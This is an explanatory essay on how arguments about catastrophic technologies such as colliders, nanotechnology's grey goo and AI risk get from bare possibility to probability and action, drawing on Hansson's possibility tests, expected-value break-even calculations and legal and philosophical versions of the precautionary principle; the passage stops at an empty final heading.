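# From Mere Possibility to Actionable Probability in Arguments about Catastrophic Technologies

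## What lies between "it could happen" and "we should act"?

Arguments about catastrophic technologies usually begin with a possibility and end with a recommendation. Opponents of particle colliders have asked whether the machines could destroy the Earth. Critics of nanotechnology, the engineering of devices at the scale of molecules, have warned of self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Economists now calculate how much governments should spend to lower the chance of a disaster from artificial intelligence (AI). In each case, somebody wants a halt, a rule or a budget because something terrible could happen. That reason is incomplete, since almost anything could happen in some sense of "could", and nobody can guard against all of it. Philosophy, probability theory and cost-benefit analysis supply most of the vocabulary for describing what is missing.

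### What "can" means

By the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. This excludes a married bachelor but not a talking teapot. Physical possibility is narrower, because the event must also be consistent with the laws of nature, which rule out travel faster than light. People may still be unable to bring about a physically possible event. The encyclopedia's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of traveling from London to New York in under an hour, which people cannot do because nobody has built a fast enough plane.

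"Possible for all we know" is a different kind of claim, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. Something is epistemically possible for a person when nothing in that person's information rules it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains that this varies from person to person and from day to day, unlike logical and physical possibility. Even something impossible can be epistemically possible. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician with neither a proof nor a counterexample can truly say that the conjecture may be true and that it may be false, although one of these is mathematically impossible.

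The philosopher Ian Hacking devised a case, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that bears on warnings. The mate of a salvage ship makes some arithmetic mistakes while working from an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows anything to the contrary, but a more careful reading of the log would show that the wrecked ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Many people judge that the mate said something false. If they are right, "we can't rule it out" is a weak claim from someone who has not made the obvious checks.

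People use "can" and "could" for all of these in everyday speech, and may switch senses without noticing. In a dialogue from *Varieties of Modality*, Caesar correctly says that he could have left the palace, because the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra replies, also correctly, that he could not have left, because he had promised to meet her there.

The same shift in meaning does more harm in arguments about catastrophe. Someone who claims that self-replicating machines can wipe out humanity may mean only that no known law of physics forbids such machines. A listener takes this to mean that engineers could build one, and an official who hears the claim third-hand concludes that there is a real chance that this will happen. Each step needs evidence that the previous one did not. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) that nobody knew whether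 the feared nanodevices would ever be technologically feasible. The meaning of reassurances can shift too. "It can't happen" sometimes means that nobody has yet worked out how to do it, which offers little reassurance while people are trying.

Hansson also shows how to repair a loose "can". One person warns another that cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can be deadly too, and nobody can give up everything. The first speaker replies that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. This answers the point about eggs because it replaces a bare possibility with a probability. Hansson calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it skips this step and draws its conclusion from "can" alone.

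### Two meanings of probability

Possibility has no degrees, whereas probability runs from 0 to 1. The figure about smokers is a frequency, which is the share of cases in some group, called a reference class, in which the event occurs. Anyone can count frequencies, but only when there are cases to count. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. A technology that does not yet exist has no record, and nobody would be left to record human extinction.

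Even with plenty of data, a probability estimate depends on the choice of reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among those groups. The frequencies alone do not determine which of them is his probability.

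Credence, the other common meaning, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Bets are a traditional way to measure it. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Because credences apply even to events that can happen only once, most published probabilities of unprecedented catastrophe are credences or build on them. However, credences can be consistent with one another and still be baseless. On the most permissive theory, a rational person's credences need only obey the rules of probability and change in the standard way as evidence arrives. Two people could meet both conditions while one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in a billion.

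Some theorists add that a rational person gives every possibility a probability above zero, a requirement known as regularity. Others reject it. Even if regularity is correct, it only gets an argument from "this is possible" to "this has some positive probability", which could be one in a trillion.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

People use "risk" to mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking) or its probability. In a further, technical sense, it means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this sense to an influential American study of reactor safety in 1975.

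Decision theorists draw a distinction that cuts across these usages. A person decides *under risk* when the relevant probabilities are available, as at a roulette table, and *under uncertainty* when they are missing or only partly available. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty. Outside textbook cases with fair dice, hardly anyone knows a probability exactly, so treating a decision as one under risk is a simplification that people choose because it is useful. This simplification is reasonable for a machine part with a long service history, but much less so for a new type of part.

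Hansson uses the term "great uncertainty" for decisions in which the options or outcomes, as well as the probabilities, are not fully known. *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (Hansson 1996) distinguishes four things the decision-maker may not know: what the options are, what consequences some of them have, whether the experts are reliable, and how to value the results. With technologies that nobody has built yet, decision-makers tend to lack several of these kinds of knowledge at once, about the promised benefits as much as the dangers. Hansson concluded that conventional risk analysis, which developed around reactor accidents and toxic chemicals, had little to offer the debate over nanotechnology. Anyone who does assign a probability to such a danger has to explain how they arrived at it.

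### Expected value and the break-even reduction

Where probabilities are to hand, the standard way to combine them with what is at stake is expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For three outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and values *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, it is

*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃.

Not everyone accepts the expected number of deaths as a measure of how bad a danger is. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Both have an expected death toll of one, yet there are moral reasons to treat one as more serious, and advocates of precaution would give priority to preventing the large, unlikely accident.

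Expected value turns a warning into a calculation about a particular action. The *baseline risk* is the probability of the catastrophe if nothing more is done about it. The *risk reduction* is the amount by which the action lowers that probability. If the baseline is 3 in 1,000 and the action brings it down to 2 in 1,000, the risk reduction is 1 in 1,000. With *r* for the risk reduction, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost, the rule is to act if

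*r* × *L* > *C*.

The *break-even reduction* is the smallest risk reduction at which the expected benefit equals the cost, that is, *C* divided by *L*.

Suppose a programme costs 10 billion dollars and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive. Take the world's population as 8.2 billion and value each life at 10 million dollars. The loss is then 82 quadrillion dollars, and the break-even reduction is

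10,000,000,000 ÷ 82,000,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000012,

or about 1 in 8 million. A cut of that size saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and 1,000 lives at 10 million dollars each come to 10 billion dollars. On this arithmetic the programme is exactly as good as one that costs the same and saves 1,000 people for certain. Many disputes about tiny probabilities are at bottom disputes about whether those two programmes really are equally good.

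The 10 million dollars is a round figure for what economists call the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay 50 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Current American figures are higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at 13.7 million dollars for 2024, and the US health department's *Standard RIA Values 2025* gives a range from 6.3 to 20.7 million.

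One can object that the method extends a result from small personal risks to the death of everybody, applies an American figure to people with much lower incomes, and leaves out all future generations. None of these objections changes the result much. Across the health department's whole range, the break-even reduction moves only from about 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 17 million. If the true loss were a hundred times smaller than in the example, the programme would still pay for itself with a reduction of 1 in 82,000.

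With stakes this large, an opponent of the programme gains little by arguing over the size of the loss, so the main question is whether anyone has shown that the programme would reduce the risk. Even a tiny reduction is hard to show, because no trial could detect a change of 1 in 8 million in the probability of something that has never happened. The case therefore has to rest on an understanding of how the harm would come about and how the programme would interrupt it. It also has to account for side effects, since one that raised the risk by 1 in 8 million would cancel the benefit. Supporters can't simply assert that the programme must help by that much, because supporters of rival schemes could assert the same. Philosophers study this problem in its simplest form as Pascal's mugging.

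Similar calculations have appeared in real debates. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, multiplied 5 million dollars by the world's population and found that the result looked "extremely unfavorable" for such machines. With a loss that large, nearly everything depends on the probability assigned to it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) used the same value of 10 million dollars per life as the example above. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year of American output per head. He estimated that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national output a year against it could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment", which is what most of the disagreement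 is about.

These results do not rely on any special concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

The calculation so far omits the baseline risk, and no action can remove more risk than there is. Analysts of security spending account for this limit. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart use four quantities: the consequences of a successful attack, its likelihood, how much a measure reduces the risk, and the measure's cost. If we state the reduction as a share of the baseline risk, the 10-billion-dollar programme has to achieve the following.

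| Baseline risk | Share of it that the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0012% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1 million | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | more than all of it |

Someone who puts the baseline at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 can therefore both support the programme, provided they believe it does some good. At 1 in 10 million, it is a waste of money even if it works perfectly.

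### What an argument has to supply

To get from a possible harm to a case for action, an argument needs a specific route to the harm, some evidence, an action that lowers the risk, and a reduction in risk large enough to justify the action's drawbacks. Without a route, we can't tell what to interrupt, or whether the danger belongs to this technology more than to any other. The evidence need not amount to scientific proof, but it must give some basis for suspicion. If mechanics have reason to suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, the airline should delay the flight before anyone has confirmed the fault, because a needless delay is a much smaller mistake than a crash.

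The step people most often skip is showing that the proposed action would reduce the risk. A high baseline risk shows that a problem is serious, but every proposed remedy could still be useless. Stopping a technology also loses whatever good it would have done, which for a medical device might be many lives saved.

Writers on risk disagree about how much of each ingredient is enough, and especially about what to do when the numbers are poor or missing. Supporters of precaution would permit or require protective action before a harm is scientifically established. Others defend probability cutoffs below which a regulator, or any sensible person, may ignore a danger. Advocates of numerical estimation would assign figures, even rough ones, to the baseline risk, the reduction and the loss, and compare the result with the cost.

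## When is a bare possibility a reason to act?

Debates about technologies that do not exist yet often lack usable probabilities. Hansson therefore studied the arguments themselves, to find out which mere possibility arguments deserve attention even when nobody can say how likely the outcome is.

Opponents of a technology use the negative form:

1. *A* can lead to *B*.
2. *B* should not happen.
3. Therefore, we should not do *A*.

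Supporters use the positive form:

1. *A* can lead to *B*.
2. *B* should happen.
3. Therefore, we should do *A*.

If *A* is the development of nanotechnology, *B* might be a new means of mind control in the negative form and a device that clears plaque from arteries in the positive form. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion in either form, because *A* may have other effects that matter more, and *B* may be just as likely without *A*.

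Some of these arguments are still good enough to act on. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody tells him to stop, because it may be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down, since he gives up only a moment's amusement by doing so. Hansson is much less persuaded by the argument that research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a target organ should stop because they may have toxic effects that appear only after years of use. The devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so patients might lose a cure if the research stopped.

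The main problem with mere possibility arguments is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of them. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. A possibility that applies equally to every option doesn't help us choose between them, so Hansson would usually disregard it. He suggests testing whether a possibility is specific to one technology by checking whether the same argument applies to other technologies that people might develop.

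People tend to consider only the possibilities that others have already presented to them, or those that suit their existing view. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that this selection is especially likely to be biased when only one side has well-funded or passionate campaigners. The public may then believe that all the possibilities support the same conclusion.

### Two tests

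Hansson's *test of alternative effects* compares a possible outcome of an action with a rival outcome of the same action. Suppose an opponent argues against *A* because it could lead to something bad, *B*. The argument fails if *A* could also lead to a good outcome, *B′*, that is at least as plausible as *B* and at least as urgent to bring about as *B* is to avoid. If the two outcomes are equally urgent, they cancel out and the decision stays open. Likewise, an argument that *A* could lead to something good fails if *A* could also lead to a bad outcome that is at least as plausible and at least as urgent to avoid.

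One argument against nanotechnology is that it may lead to insect-sized flying robots that armies could use for attack. A defender can reply that the same robots could gather intelligence, and that countries with reliable information about each other are less likely to go to war. The opponent may then point out that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender may answer that the robots would leave terrorists with fewer places to hide. Hansson does not settle the dispute, though the test reveals an assumption on each side. He concedes that the link between intelligence and peace is controversial, but so is the opponent's assumption that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

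The *test of alternative causes* checks whether the outcome depends on the action at all. A negative argument fails if *B*, or something equally bad, is at least as plausible without *A* as *B* is with *A*. Some critics warned of a "nano divide", a growing inequality between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology can be expected to create such a divide, including those that would be funded in place of nanotechnology. This doesn't make the inequality acceptable, but someone who objects to nanotechnology in particular has to show that it would widen the gap more than the alternatives would.

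The same test applies to promised benefits. Some supporters of nanotechnology said it could provide cheap desalination. Nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else, so the possibility was at most a reason to fund research in general. To make it a reason to fund nanotechnology in particular, supporters would need a credible outline of how nanotechnology would remove the salt.

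### From the tests to a decision

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

Science can sometimes settle the question at step 2. In 1969, some people proposed precautions against "polywater", an alleged form of water that would convert all natural water into itself and so destroy life on Earth. Its supposed properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Other cases need both science and the tests. As Hansson explains, no study can prove with certainty that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella never contributes to autism in anyone.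 But studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The remaining possibility that the vaccine contributes to autism is of the same kind as the possibility that riding a merry-go-round does, or that the vaccine protects against autism.

In step 4, Hansson judges seriousness by three criteria: novelty, the absence of limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems. These criteria pick out harms that would be hard to foresee, contain or undo, so learning from mistakes is a poor strategy, but they don't measure how likely those harms are.

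Step 5 relies on a method that *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007) describes in detail. The decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and judges it each time by present values and by what was known when it was made. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire. The owner can still defend the purchase, because a fire was possible and the alarm would have saved lives. If the building does catch fire, the owner may regret not buying a much more expensive sprinkler system, but can still defend that decision because a fire was improbable and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

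The aim is to find an option that is morally acceptable from every such viewpoint. Hansson admits that there may not be one when the stakes are high. Let *f*(*a*, *v*) be the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*. The decision-maker then finds the worst value of *f* for each option, and chooses the option whose worst value is lowest:

choose *a* to minimize max*ᵥ* *f*(*a*, *v*).

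In practice, this means asking when each option would be hardest to defend. If the decision-maker would no longer be there to look back on the choice, a hypothetical judge with the same moral standards can do so instead. The method would require such a judge in the case of human extinction.

### Grey goo

The most famous fear about nanotechnology is a good test of these ideas. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about "assemblers", molecular machines that could build things, including copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as grey goo.

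Later technical arguments described the danger much more specifically. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology concluded that grey goo would need five capabilities in one tiny package. It would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry complete blueprints and the computers to read them, break down random chemicals into feedstock, and turn the feedstock into new machines. A factory for molecular products would need only tiny fabricators, which would stop working if removed. The center therefore saw no risk that such manufacturing would accidentally produce grey goo, but it thought somebody might build it on purpose, since the laws of physics did not appear to rule it out.

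Drexler also changed the emphasis of his warning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he argued, with support from his colleague Chris Phoenix, that machines that do not copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. He complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate. In a later edition of his original book, *Engines of Creation*, he blamed a misreading of the book for making molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

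These reassurances came largely from people who wanted the technology to go ahead, and the claim about accidents assumes that engineers will choose the factory design. Even so, a list of five capabilities is more useful than the bare claim that something can happen, because other engineers can check how hard each capability would be to achieve and watch for attempts to combine them.

Whether the warning passes Hansson's tests depends on what it is meant to stop. If it is meant to stop all research on molecular nanotechnology, the usual benefits do not defeat it, since cheap energy and better medicine are less urgent than preserving the biosphere. The warning has more difficulty with the test of alternative causes. Freitas and Merkle argue that a ban would not stop everyone and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defenses, making the world more dangerous. If they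 are right, grey goo is no less plausible with the ban than without it. But they rely on two forecasts, one about bans and one about defenses, and the technology critic Bill Joy thought any shield against grey goo would itself be too dangerous to deploy. The tests identify what the two sides need to argue about but do not settle the dispute.

The case for acting on a bare possibility is clearer when the proposed ban is narrow. In 2000 Robert Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on hardware experiments with autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials, while allowing computer simulations to continue. Phoenix and Drexler likewise wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. The warning passes both tests as an argument against building those particular devices, because factories could deliver the benefits without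 them and this danger cannot arise unless someone builds them. It also has all three marks of seriousness, and engineers, like the visitor with the pistol, would lose little by heeding it.

### Does probability come back in?

Both tests depend on the phrase "no less plausible", which looks like a comparison of probabilities. Hansson anticipated this objection and defined the condition so that it holds if *B′* is at least as plausible as *B*, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. People can therefore use the tests without restating their arguments in terms of plausibility. The condition is meant to stop them from arguing from bare possibilities when they have contrary information that is probabilistic or close to it.

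The answer shows that the tests need no numbers, but it still relies on probability. Calling one outcome at least as plausible as another ranks them by likelihood, and the pistol case depends on such a ranking. Pulling the trigger might also set off a chain of events that prevents a war, which would be more urgent than saving one visitor. We dismiss that possibility because we know enough about pistols to judge it far less plausible than the pistol being loaded. The warning to the visitor rests on the same knowledge, so it was never quite a bare possibility.

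The tests are easier to abuse when less is known. If nobody can tell which of two speculations is more plausible, an invented benefit can cancel an invented danger. Ranking speculations by plausibility also doesn't settle the matter when *B′* is slightly less plausible than *B* but far more important. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has argued that plausibility is hard to define or apply, and harder still when people judge what would be plausible within an imagined future. The dispute over insect-sized robots requires that kind of judgment, because both sides have to imagine a world with the robots and then guess whether they would prevent wars there.

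Hansson's method of retrospection is more open to probability, allowing it as evidence wherever people have it. Where they don't, Hansson holds that non-numerical comparisons can still be useful. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls the symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests treating them as rules of thumb for building better arguments piece by piece. Hansson similarly sees the two tests as a beginning, useful for removing untenable arguments so that people can examine the rest properly.

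### Kent's risk from fundamental physics

The physicist Adrian Kent, an early critic of safety reports on particle colliders, has put numbers on a possibility at least as speculative as grey goo. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) suggests that there may be physics beyond quantum theory that would make computers, and with them AI, much more powerful. If humans can steer AI well, Kent would prefer that they discover this physics while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards, rather than have AI discover it later, when it is designing itself. He therefore wants a larger research effort now.

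Kent recognizes that a tiny probability of an enormous impact can be used to justify almost anything. Before anyone is persuaded by such an argument, he asks for a lower bound on the probability *p*, an upper bound on the impact *I*, and a search for other hypotheses whose *p* × *I* is at least as high. The lower bound prevents the argument from relying on a probability that might be practically zero, and the upper bound stops its supporters from inflating the stakes without limit. These bounds do not establish a minimum for *p* × *I*, which would also require a lower bound on the impact.

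His own credences for the two routes he considers are as follows.

| Hypothesis | New kinds of measurement | New laws connected with consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| The new physics exists | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It makes computing much more powerful in theory | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| It does so in the medium term | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kent goes well beyond arguing from mere possibility. He describes a route from the physics to the harm, separates the steps, and gives a figure for each that other physicists can dispute. His scan also deals with the unlimited supply of possibilities by comparing them to decide which deserve attention.

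The figures are still one physicist's considered judgments, and Kent says he has no definitive answers to the questions they raise. He argues that even credences a thousand times smaller would justify supporting research, unless the problem of tiny probabilities requires a very large discount. He calls for a larger, collaborative effort to explore these questions and for much broader testing of quantum theory. But the paper gives no figure for the impact or for how much the research would improve humanity's prospects, and without both, nobody can work out how much such a program would be worth as protection against the danger.

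In his scan, Kent compares his hypothesis with other dangers and opportunities, but applying Hansson's test of alternative effects would mean checking whether the proposed research could itself cause harm. An early discovery, for example, might give developers much more powerful AI before they know how to control it. Kent acknowledges that expert opinion on whether humans can steer AI well "ranges from hubris to despair". For experts nearer despair, the same credences could be a reason to delay the research.

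## How much evidence does the precautionary principle ask for?

When governments restrict a product before scientists have confirmed that it does harm, they often cite the precautionary principle. The UN General Assembly recognized the principle in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, and governments later wrote it into agreements on climate change and biodiversity. They have never settled on one wording. Some versions only stop officials from using doubt as an excuse for delay, while others would ban anything that its makers cannot show to be safe.

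Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, break the principle into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be, and what response is due when an activity meets both conditions. Adjusting any of the three can make a version of the principle stricter.

The evidence condition mixes the probability of the harm with the quality of the evidence for that probability. One activity might have a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, based on excellent evidence, while another might have an 80% chance, based on a flimsy estimate. It isn't obvious which a cautious regulator should restrict first.

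### Four legal versions

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Participants in a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, wrote a stricter one. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes both as standard formulations. Two more come from the European Union, one in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) and the other in a 2002 court judgment in a case brought by the drug company Pfizer.

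| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links are unproven | Precautionary measures |
| European Commission | Effects inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection | A preliminary scientific evaluation that gives "reasonable grounds for concern" | Anything from a research project to a ban |
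| Pfizer judgment | A risk to health above the level that the authorities accept | Scientific support, though not proof | Authorities may act, with wide discretion |

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers the Rio version close to a truism because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before allowing a cost-effective measure against serious damage. Knowing which measures are cost-effective is harder. It requires some idea of how likely the damage is and how much a measure would help, which officials often lack.

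*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes the Wingspread statement as a strong version of the principle, under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies action at any cost. The statement's wording is a little milder, because it requires a "threat" and allows only "some" causal links to remain unproven. But it sets no limit on cost and does not explain what makes a possibility a threat.

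The Commission gave officials more of a procedure. They must first identify the dangerous effects and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Any measure they take should be proportionate, be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and be open to review as the science develops. The Commission accepted that the right response may be to do nothing, and it denied that precaution means seeking zero risk. It considered how much risk is acceptable to be a political question.

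The Pfizer case tested these ideas. In December 1998 the EU's Council of national ministers banned the use of four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to people, so that the drugs would stop working as medicines. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Danish doctors did not yet use antibiotics of that class.

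The Court of First Instance upheld the ban, ruling that the Council did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait for it to materialize. But the court also ruled that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. In a companion judgment issued the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it added that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk. It noted that a purely hypothetical risk is an especially poor basis for regulating additives because nobody can prove that an additive is free of all present and future risk.

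The judgment excludes arguments from mere possibility, but the standard of evidence it sets is not high. Three scientific studies on the link to resistance in humans were enough, even though the scientific committee had been unconvinced. The authorities could depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. They could also decide what probability of harm was too high for society to accept. The court in *Alpharma* called this limit a "critical probability threshold" but did not give a number.

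### Four philosophical versions

Philosophers and other scholars have tried to work out when strong precaution is rational. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would stop people from crossing a road to collect a fortune. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet these conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

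- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats under consideration are realistic.

A food dye that makes sweets slightly brighter but may cause birth defects fits these conditions well, whereas a new medical technology fits them badly because patients care a great deal about the gains. The fourth condition excludes invented disasters, but only if somebody can say which threats are realistic, which is usually what people disagree about.

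The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is among the principle's best-known critics, but in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defends a version for catastrophic harm. He argues that regulators should take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously even when it is very unlikely, and may pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may sometimes aim to eliminate the worst case, provided they consider the costs and the new risks this would create. Sunstein's version is thus mostly an amended form of cost-benefit analysis. It addresses how regulators should respond to a catastrophic risk much more than what evidence should convince them that there is one.

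Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) is more specific about evidence. In one formulation that Boyer-Kassem quotes, an activity should be phased out or heavily restricted if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Steel combines such rules with a proportionality requirement, made up of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not condemn the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, less costly ones are better, other things being equal.

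The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors defend the strictest of these versions in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). If a policy has a suspected risk of severe harm on a global scale, they would forbid it unless its safety is scientifically near-certain. Their argument concerns ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. If each exposure to a danger has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is

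(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years but only a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand. Ruin eventually becomes practically certain, however attractive each gamble looks by itself. Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which they think could do harm that spreads through the whole system. They generally exempt nuclear power because they expect its accidents to stay local.

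The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the risk recurs at a similar level. If people learn from experience and *p* halves with each exposure, the total risk of ruin never exceeds 2*p*. The formula also takes *p* as given, so it shows why a small but real chance of ruin matters but doesn't help anyone tell whether a suspected danger has a real chance of happening.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

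Critics including Sunstein argue that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralyzing, because almost any policy could lead to disaster, and so could the precautions against it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention two standard examples: a ban on pesticides may help malaria spread in poor countries, and limits on nuclear energy may leave people short of power. If possible disaster is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out both using pesticides and banning them.

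Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, replies that the objection defeats some versions of the principle and sets a standard for the others. A sound version requires weighing the drawbacks and risks of precaution and examining the status quo as critically as the new technology. Munthe adds that simple comparisons leave out the option of delaying the decision to gather better information, although waiting has drawbacks too.

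Steel's consistency requirement shows what this reply involves. If the rule forbids anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe, it forbids both the pesticide and the ban. A supporter then has to require better evidence or a worse harm until the rule forbids only one of them. If there is good evidence that the ban would bring back malaria and only speculation that the pesticide would destroy an ecosystem, the stricter standard would block the ban and allow the pesticide. This removes the paralysis, but only because the supporter now compares the evidence on both sides, much as Hansson's test of alternative effects compares the plausibility of rival outcomes.

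Defenders of absolute versions of the principle cannot use this reply. The theologian Hans Jonas proposed in 1979 that nobody may ever risk the extermination of humanity, however unlikely. Munthe objects that every option carries some slight risk of this kind. If he is right, Jonas's rule forbids every option.

### Peterson's contradiction

Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent* (2006) attacks the principle from a different direction. Peterson used a minimal version that he thought every supporter must accept. It compares two acts that could each lead to an equally bad "fatal" outcome, his term for a catastrophe. We should prefer the act that makes the catastrophe less likely, provided that the catastrophe is not negligibly unlikely and that the difference between the acts is large enough. He combined this rule with three further conditions:

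- *Dominance*: we do not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- *Total order*: our preferences rank all the acts and do not go round in circles.
- *Archimedes*: some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe can exactly balance a change in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes.

The four together are contradictory. Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle is the one to give up, at least as a rule for choosing between acts. He still allowed it a role in guiding beliefs.

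Boyer-Kassem attacked three premises of the argument. Peterson's framework needs a list of all the possible outcomes, but some writers think precaution matters most when nobody can write such a list. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for example, came as a surprise. Boyer-Kassem also rejected the Archimedean condition because it contradicts the idea behind the principle, which is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. An argument that assumes both will naturally reach a contradiction.

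Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version counts only the most likely catastrophe for each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. As an illustration, suppose the first repair would kill the team in any of eight scenarios, each with a probability of 4%, and the second would kill them in a single scenario with a probability of 10%. Peterson's rule compares 4% with 10% and favors the first repair, although the total risk of that repair is 32%.

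Stefánsson thinks this can be fixed. If the eight scenarios all have the same results, decision theorists would normally merge them into one, and Peterson's rule would then favor the second repair. Stefánsson also restricts the rule to cases with only one possible catastrophe per act. A general principle that gives bad results even in these simple cases has a serious problem.

### Two provisos and their price

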